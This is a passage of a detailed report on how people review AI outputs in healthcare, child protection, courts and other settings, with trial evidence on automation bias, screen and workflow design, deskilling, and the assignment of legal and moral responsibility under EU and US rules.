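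A smaller gap does not prove that the workers spotted any bias. Suppose following the tool would mean investigating 60% of reports about Black children and 40% of those about white children. If workers ignored it in half of the cases in each group and decided those by tossing a coin, the rates would become 55% and 45%, halving the gap.

The workers seem to have done more than this. One consulted a family's criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug use, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the child's present situation. If Black parents are more likely to have old convictions, ignoring those convictions narrows the gap even when the worker isn't thinking about race. GroupLens does not establish whether the workers intended to reduce disparities.

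Rittenhouse (2026) instead compared decisions made with and without the tool. Introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. An analysis of false positives and false negatives suggested that children in both groups were better off. Together, the two studies suggest that staff using the tool produced smaller disparities than either the staff or the tool would have alone.

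Some laboratory staff can check an output directly by comparing it with the cells on the slide, and they may see enough samples to notice a pattern. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, which is based on interviews in the UK, a biomedical scientist recalled discovering that an AI was underreporting certain cell abnormalities in patients from minorities, after which the team double-checked everything.

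Reviewers who know more than the model can still override it unfairly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges who received algorithmic advice on sentencing. Although judges know far more about a case than a risk score can contain, race predicted when they departed from the advice, and Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. The review suggests that the judges' own bias may be responsible. A court that relied on these overrides to correct a biased score could end up with more bias.

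### What one person can see and what takes pooled data

Reviewers are most likely to catch a biased output when they have evidence the model lacked or misread, such as a caller's alarming account or a blood test that contradicts a pulse oximeter. They can then correct the output without knowing the model's error rate for the group.

Without such evidence, a doctor can hardly tell a model that misses 20% of sick patients in one group and 10% in another from a model that misses 10% in both. Pooling many doctors' cases makes the difference obvious. If 50 doctors each see 20 sick patients from the first group, a model that misses 10% should miss about 100 of the 1,000, and chance would rarely take the total above 120. A model that misses 20% should miss about 200.

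*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates overseeing single outputs from monitoring a system over days or weeks, and assigns fairness between groups to monitoring. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that merely including a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful outcomes.

Reviewers' own decisions also need to be pooled, because a fair model can still lead to unfair decisions if people override it more often for one group. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends continuously monitoring decisions made with AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For a recruiter who makes a dozen choices a month, those data would have to cover years, or a whole department, to reveal a pattern.

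Pooled figures can also mislead, even when there are enough cases. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model appeared to work substantially better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for white patients, but the difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. A hospital that relied on the first result might have decided that its Black patients needed no further checks.

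Reviewers can help direct these checks. A doctor who has seen four misses in a year can't tell bias from bad luck, but can report the patients' group and symptoms to whoever holds the pooled records. The hospital can then look for the same error among all similar patients, including those the model cleared.

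## Designing the screen, the workflow and the training of reviewers

Pooled records can expose a biased model, but reviewers see each new case through a screen. A hospital can change what the screen shows, in what order, and how much time the reviewer gets, all without changing the model. Researchers have tested only some of these options well.

### Answering before the output appears

A doctor who writes down an answer before seeing the model's output can't anchor that answer on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether this leads to better diagnoses in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then consulted the model.

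| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which is harder to attribute to chance. The model was better than the doctors at these cases, so doctors who stuck to their first answers often did worse as a result. The trial used the model's real output, with no planted errors, so it can't show how well answering first protects doctors from bad advice.

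The order also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had entered them first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A language model that has read the doctor's opinion does not give an independent one, so the software should store the doctor's answer without passing it to the model.

Doctors who answered before seeing the model's output took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), though this difference could be due to chance. The best reason to have doctors answer first is that the hospital can record that answer and use it to measure the model's influence on them.

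### Showing how confident the model is

The evidence is mixed on whether displaying the model's confidence helps reviewers. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's probabilities and became no more accurate on average. Berger and colleagues note that whether confidence was displayed didn't explain which of the 106 pooled experiments had good results.

A trial posted in June 2026 had more success with a simpler display. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested it on 72 doctors with training in AI, which had not been enough to protect doctors in the earlier trial by the same research group. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations, and the other half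 also saw two cues:

- **An accuracy cue** at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- **A traffic light** and a percentage next to each recommendation showed how confident three language models were that it was right.

According to the trial's registry entry, the software set the light's colour by averaging the three models' confidence ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

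Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. This is encouraging for a change that is so easy to make, but the true effect could be small. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the accuracy figure contributed.

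### When the checking models share the error

The traffic light can warn the doctor of a mistake only if the models behind it detect it. According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, these models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 helped to check advice that came from ChatGPT-5.1. It may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but it is less likely to flag one of its own, so the light probably worked better in the trial than it would on real errors.

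Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. When one model graded another, the grading model marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

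Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong diagnoses, three other models check them, and the screen shows a green light when none of the three objects. Each checker misses 40 of the errors. If their misses are independent, about 6 wrong diagnoses (100 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get a green light. If all three miss the same 30, at least 30 do, even though each checker still misses only 40. A doctor who has learned to trust the green light will check those 30 least carefully.

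Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. Averaging can also hide a low rating. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% would average 92% and turn the light orange instead of red. Showing the lowest rating would catch more errors but also produce more false warnings. A hospital should also have doctors check a random sample of green cases in full, since they can't see from the screen which ones are wrong.

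### When explanations help

An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than solving the case. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this is why AI has helped more with reading images than with open-ended diagnosis. A mark on a mammogram points to one place, and the radiologist can look there in seconds. But to check a fluent paragraph in favour of a rare disease, the doctor has to go back through the history and test results and consider the alternatives, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis. A busy doctor may instead judge the paragraph by how convincing it sounds. No trial has tested this idea directly, but it fits the results so far.

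It also suggests that a language model could show on the screen the blood result its argument depends on, with the date, or link to the relevant passage of a guideline. The doctor can then check that the evidence exists, but not whether the model has left anything out.

Many explanations don't offer even this. Software often produces a heatmap or a list of important factors after the prediction, using an approximation of the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a tiny change to the input can alter these explanations, and that two methods can contradict each other about the same output. The explanations may persuade a doctor to trust a wrong answer, and heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model.

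In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations were associated with better results only when people were also told the correct answers, though just 24 of the pooled results involved both. Without explanations, this feedback made no clear difference.

When the model misses something, no explanation appears on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it supports hiding the AI's marks until the radiologist has searched the whole image.

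### Making it easy to correct the model

Software often makes accepting an output easier than rejecting it, for example by requiring a form only for rejections. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues measured the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online participants. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right number whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the rest only had to mark it.

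People who had to supply the number made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra effort made people more reluctant to reject anything. Whether this matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In cancer screening, where a missed error may be far worse than an unnecessary second look, a form that discourages rejections is a bad idea.

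Beck and colleagues recommend having one person judge the output and another enter the correction. A radiologist could reject a mark with one click and leave the detailed coding to a colleague. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises offering specific alternatives instead of an empty text box, because choosing takes less effort than writing. On a medical screen, though, a list of alternatives could also anchor the doctor's judgement, so it should appear only after the doctor has rejected the output.

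A button that makes errors easy to correct doesn't help people find them. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, which they could check against the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

### Feedback, time and training

Radiologists rarely hear about the cancers they dismissed, so feedback from ordinary practice is one-sided. Training on old cases with known outcomes avoids this problem, because the software can show the correct answer right after the doctor decides, whatever the decision was.

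The evidence on time per case is weak. Time pressure made the pathologists' errors in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment larger, but not more frequent. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy before adjustment for other characteristics. After adjustment, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. People may slow down because a case is hard, so these comparisons can't show the effect of giving reviewers more time. A hospital can at least rule out workloads that leave too little time to examine each image properly.

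Paying for accuracy made no difference either. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the top 10%, which may have been too little to matter. Attitudes towards AI were a better predictor. Sceptical participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. But more than half of the figures that counted towards the scores were wrong, so this doesn't mean that a hospital should teach doctors to distrust a good model.

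There is even less evidence on training. The doctors who followed planted errors after 20 hours of instruction were not compared with an untrained group, so the training may have helped, though not enough. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then practised with a chatbot, and notes that little research exists on such teaching. Practising on cases where the model is sometimes wrong, then seeing the correct answers, seems more promising than a lecture alone because it gives doctors the feedback that most experiments left out.

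### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on software may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

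| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

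This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The doctors were also much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (648 without AI and 734 with it) compared with 795 before. They may therefore have examined each bowel more quickly. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against attributing the fall to AI alone.

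A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
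| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

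The Norwegian trial tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the trial isn't a direct replication. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues that is closer to the Polish one, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years of AI use. If doctors were improving with practice, that may have hidden a loss in this study too. The evidence makes loss of skill a reasonable concern, but not an established effect.

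Even a real loss of skill might not make patients worse off while doctors are using the AI. In 44 trials that Zhou summarises, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. The danger is greatest when the AI fails, when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it, or when it misses something that a more practised doctor would have seen.

The usual remedy, having doctors do some cases without AI, may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, practice alone didn't prevent it. Adding feedback might help, but nobody has shown that it does.

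*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes regular audits of doctors' unaided performance. A clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, so it can't judge one doctor from a few days' work. For mammograms and other images, testing doctors on old cases works better, because the clinic can include many more cancers than doctors would normally see and no patient goes without a helpful tool.

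### A schedule for 100 flagged cases a day

Suppose a breast-screening clinic uses the model from the earlier example, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity, to screen about 926 women a day, 1% of whom have cancer. The model flags 100 women, of whom about 8 have cancer, and clears 826, of whom about 1 does. Two radiologists each have five hours for reading, or 600 minutes in total. The times below are assumptions that a clinic would replace with its own measurements.

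| Task | Cases | Minutes per case | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading of flagged cases | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Random sample of cleared cases | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Old cases with known results | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Second reading | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Settling disagreements (both radiologists) | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | | | 570 |

This leaves 30 minutes for delays. The radiologist first reads the images for two minutes without seeing the model's score or marks, then records an answer. The output then appears, and the radiologist has a minute to reconsider. The software mixes the cleared and old cases into the same list. Radiologists will still know that most cases in the list are flagged, but not where the flag is or how high the score was.

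Forty of the flagged cases get a second reading:

| Reason for a second reading | Cases |
|---|---|
| The first radiologist dismissed one of the highest scores | 12 |
| The first radiologist changed their answer after seeing the output | 10 |
| The first radiologist was unsure | 8 |
| Random choice from the rest | 10 |

The second radiologist sees neither the model's output nor the first reading. The random cases matter because the other three groups leave out most cases in which the radiologist and the model confidently agreed, and both may have been wrong in some of those.

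Each radiologist reads five old cases a day, about half without AI and the rest with AI outputs, some of which are wrong. The biopsy result appears as soon as the radiologist has answered. Over 220 working days, each radiologist does about 550 unaided readings. If half of these cases contain cancer, the clinic can estimate the radiologist's unaided sensitivity to within about five percentage points. The clinic should also watch the recall rate, because seeing the extra cancers may make radiologists more inclined to recall real patients.

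The sample of cleared cases gives much less information. At 20 cases a day, it would contain about five missed cancers a year. That is enough to reveal a serious failure but not to measure the miss rate precisely.

For every case, the software records:

- the radiologist's answer before the output appeared, and how sure they were
- the model's score and marks, and the software version
- the final judgement, with a reason chosen from a short list whether the radiologist accepted or rejected the output
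- the time spent before and after the output appeared
- any second reading, and later the biopsy result or a cancer found between screenings

Choosing a reason takes radiologists the same effort whether they accept or reject the model's output, so the form doesn't push them towards agreement. The software fills in everything except the reason and the answers.

If one radiologist is ill, the remaining 300 minutes cover only the first readings. The clinic should then postpone some of the day's screening cases instead of dropping the second readings or halving the time for each woman.

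## Assigning responsibility before the tool is used

Under the screening clinic's schedule, a radiologist looks at each flagged woman's images for two minutes, then sees the model's output and has one more minute before signing. If the radiologist clears a woman who later turns out to have cancer, she will probably ask that radiologist for an explanation. Whether the radiologist also deserves blame depends on what they could have known and done in those three minutes. The developer and the clinic influenced both, so they and the radiologist need to agree on who is responsible for what before anyone uses the software.

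### What a reviewer knows and controls

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people are responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

The radiologist controls the final judgement, since they can recall the woman or clear her whatever the score. But they did not choose the model or the threshold, and managers decide how many images they must read. If the clinic asked one radiologist for 300 readings in five hours, each reading would get one minute. The radiologist could still reject any output but would be less likely to notice when they should.

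The radiologist can see the image but not the training data. If the model clears a woman whose tumour is plainly visible, the radiologist has the information needed to catch the error and deserves blame for missing it if they didn't look properly. If the tumour is invisible even to experts who know where it later appeared, no reviewer could have caught it.

A harder case is a faint tumour in a woman from a group that the training data barely covered. The radiologist has learned from hundreds of correct outputs that a low score is reassuring, and doesn't know that a low score is less reliable for this woman. One doctor sees too few such patients to find out. But the developer could have tested the tool on this group, and the clinic could have asked for the results.

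Ignorance excuses only people who had no reasonable way to avoid it. A radiologist who skipped the training on the model's known weaknesses can't use this excuse, and neither can a hospital that installed the model without testing it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally blame a machine's manufacturer or operator because they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, and nobody wrote the rules it comes to follow. Matthias concluded that if neither can predict its behaviour, it is unfair to hold either responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

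Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that go on learning while people use them. With most diagnostic software, each version stops learning before the developer releases it. The developer can't predict which cancers that version will miss, but can estimate how many and compare the rate between groups of women. A carmaker can't predict which brakes will fail either, but still has to test them. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest for errors that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

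In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, in which people blame somebody who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave too little attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

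A doctor who signs hundreds of readings a week is in a similar position, and contracts can make it worse. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions an Alabama case in which a developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has mixed up several problems. The table applies their four gaps to breast screening:

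| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The clinic misses a cancer although everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The radiologist can't tell the woman why her score was low |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | The programme can't justify letting a score decide who gets a second reader |
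| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and act on them to prevent harm | Nobody thinks it is their job to test the software after an update |

A hospital can do most about a gap in active responsibility, because this gap exists before anyone is harmed. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) found an example in clinics in Thailand, where nurses used Google software to check photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images, often because the room had been too bright for a clear photograph. The developer had set the standard for image quality, the clinics controlled the rooms, and the nurses had to tell patients to see a specialist elsewhere.

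*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines four cases, including the Thai programme, Epic's sepsis model and the software that used health costs as a label for health needs. Agyei calls their common problem an "accountability vacuum". The term means that nobody has clearly assigned the duties or that nobody carries them out, not that there is no law.

### Whether ordinary duties close the gap

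Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), deny that learning machines create a special responsibility gap. The most practical version of this reply relies on negligence. For negligence, it is enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred and taken precautions. They need not have foreseen the particular accident. A hospital that runs an untested model is therefore negligent even if nobody can explain the output that harmed the patient.

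Organisations have duties of their own. A hospital can be at fault for giving radiologists too little time, even if every radiologist did as well as the time allowed. Employers are also usually liable for their employees' negligence, so a patient may not have to prove which member of staff made the mistake.

The reply works well for most of the failures described so far. Hospitals could have tested Epic's sepsis model on their own patients before relying on it, and the manufacturer of the cost-based software could have checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. Where everyone took reasonable care, the harm resembles a rare side effect of a drug, and society can compensate the patient without finding anyone to blame.

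The reply is less convincing about proof. Stanford HAI (2024) analysed 51 court cases about injuries involving software or AI and described the case law as sparse. The usual rules on defective products are hard to apply to software because it is intangible and opaque. A developer may therefore have a duty that injured patients can't enforce. Negligence law also applies only after somebody has been hurt, so it doesn't provide anyone for the nurse with a dark photograph to call.

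### When human oversight excuses a bad tool

Governments worried about a risky algorithm often require a person to make the final decision. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that they can do harm.

Green points to research suggesting that people can't do what the policies expect of them, because they follow wrong outputs, override right ones and rarely notice bias. Green argues that the policies make flawed tools acceptable anyway. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable fraud model by saying that a caseworker checks every flag, and the vendor can say that its product is only advisory. If a claimant wrongly loses benefits, both can blame the caseworker.

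Green wants to put the burden of justification on the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than the first step suggests. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County often resisted miscalculated scores, and radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with the software, with no loss of specificity. These results weaken Green's general claim about people, but they support the proposal, because only testing could have shown which arrangements were good.

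Another objection is that reviewers do more than catch errors. A claimant can tell a caseworker that they missed an appointment because they were in hospital, and can ask why they were refused. This has value even if the caseworker is no more accurate than the model. But the caseworker needs time to listen and the authority to change the decision, and a rule that only requires a human signature doesn't provide either of these.

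Green's proposal could also lead an agency to keep a worse method if the agency has to prove that a new tool works but not that its officials decide well without one. Most of the judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A fairer rule would require the agency to compare the tool and its reviewer with whatever the agency does now.

### The EU's rules on oversight

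The EU's AI Act divides the work of human oversight between developers and deployers. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In proportion to the risk, the reviewer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
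- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, lists further duties under the article: monitoring the system, keeping its automatic logs for at least six months, and immediately telling the developer and the authorities about a serious incident.

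These are sensible duties, but meeting them doesn't show that the oversight works. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. It does require awareness of automation bias, but such awareness has a poor record as a safeguard. Planted errors still misled doctors with AI training, and a warning did little to help Vicente and Matute's participants while the AI was giving advice.

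The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is also too short for breast screening. An interval cancer can appear two years after an all-clear, and by then a clinic that kept only the minimum would have deleted the log of what the radiologist saw.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates, which lawmakers chose to allow time for technical standards:

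| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Hiring, credit scoring, public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product that safety law already covers | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for stand-alone systems had been due to start in August 2026. According to Orrick, those that reach the market before the new date have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A recruiter could therefore keep using a model released in November 2027 under the old rules as long as the developer doesn't substantially modify it. This gives developers a reason not to improve an ageing model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which limits the problem for benefits offices and public hospitals.

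The duties for medical devices could still change. Orrick explains that the European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where the law on a particular product already contains equivalent ones.

### A right to more than an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

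The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing, the practice Green criticises. Europe's data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The EU's highest court also ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

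A bank could test itself against this standard with its existing records. If its loan officers approved 9,990 of 10,000 recommended refusals and spent 20 seconds on each, the bank would struggle to show that they had considered the applications. The time officers spend and the documents they open are better evidence than the agreement rate, because a high rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

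### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps injured people get compensation without settling who deserves blame. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive treats software as a product. An injured patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. A developer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

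This closes part of the gap that worried Matthias, because the developer can owe compensation for an error it could not have predicted in detail. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so an applicant who is wrongly refused a job or a loan has to rely on other laws. National law still governs patients' claims against a careless hospital or doctor, since the Commission has dropped a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI.

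### What the FDA expects a clinician to review

The FDA's revised January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how decision-support programs can qualify for the US exemption from medical-device regulation. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so mammography software remains a regulated device.

The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review each recommendation independently, so the guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how the program works, what data they developed it on and how well it did in tests. The program should also show which patient information it used and what was missing. The new version relaxes an earlier restriction on programs that give only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such programs if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other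 conditions.

A clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so. Reading about the training data might take half an hour, which a doctor could do once for each tool but not for each patient. The description also comes from the developer, so a doctor can check whether the argument makes sense but not whether the labels were biased. Cognizant points out that Epic's first sepsis model entered hospitals as decision-support software without FDA clearance, which left the hospitals to oversee it. In the 2021 validation, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

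Some states are adding duties for hospitals. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) report in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that new California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for AI in clinical care.

### What doctors, hospitals and manufacturers want

In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a non-binding framework for AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are close to the philosophers' conditions of control and knowledge.

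An AMA issue brief later that month gave doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties. Its main argument is that doctors can't be expected to stand between AI and patients when so much of AI's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses make one party to a contract cover the other's losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a developer's mistake.

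On 9 November, the AMA's policy-making body went further and called for laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the doctor, to be liable if a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

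The case for protecting doctors from liability for hidden defects is strong. In one of the AMA's examples, a plausible treatment recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way of checking. Protecting doctors who reject the software's advice could also help, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit for disagreeing may follow the advice against their own judgement.

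Together, however, the two protections could leave a doctor with little legal reason to check anything. Doctors would be protected if they followed a wrong output while using the tool as intended, or if they rejected a correct one. If the instructions tell radiologists to search the whole image, a radiologist who looks only at the marks has not used the tool as intended. Developers would have an incentive to write instructions so demanding that nobody could follow them in two minutes. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by protecting doctors who recorded their own opinion and a reason for the final judgement, provided that the hospital gave them enough time.

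The AMA also wants doctors to keep the final say. According to TechTarget, a framework it published in August with the Digital Medicine Society holds doctors ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals. This is compatible with the liability policy if doctors answer for the choice of treatment and developers answer for faults the doctors couldn't see. The two positions would be harder to defend together if doctors always had the final say but were never liable.

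The AMA wants stricter checks on insurers' tools. According to its announcement, its June policy calls for audits every year and after any significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Insurers would also have to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a refusal of coverage.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because a "black box" makes flaws hard to identify. Developers know more about the model, but they can't monitor it without the hospital's records, because only the hospital knows which of its patients later developed sepsis. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices based on generative AI. It opposes extra monitoring duties that apply regardless of a product's risk.

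### Stages of AI involvement

*When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable?* (*Nature*, July 2026) proposes a system of stages based on how large a role AI has in a patient's care. The stage would help identify who is responsible when care fails. This fits the principle that responsibility should follow control. A doctor is still in charge when a program reminds them of a guideline, but if the program closes an examination by itself, there is no doctor to blame.

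A tool's official role may differ from its real one. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham followed rejected far fewer of the tool's flags by the second year, although its formal role had not changed. If they were checking less carefully, AI was making more of the decision than its stage suggests. A hospital using such a scheme would have to measure how its reviewers behave and reconsider the stage when their workload changes.

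### An experiment on dividing responsibility

Hospitals often tell doctors that they remain fully responsible for every decision, partly in the hope that this will make them careful. In a randomised experiment, Liu and Wu tested whether it does (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, July 2026).

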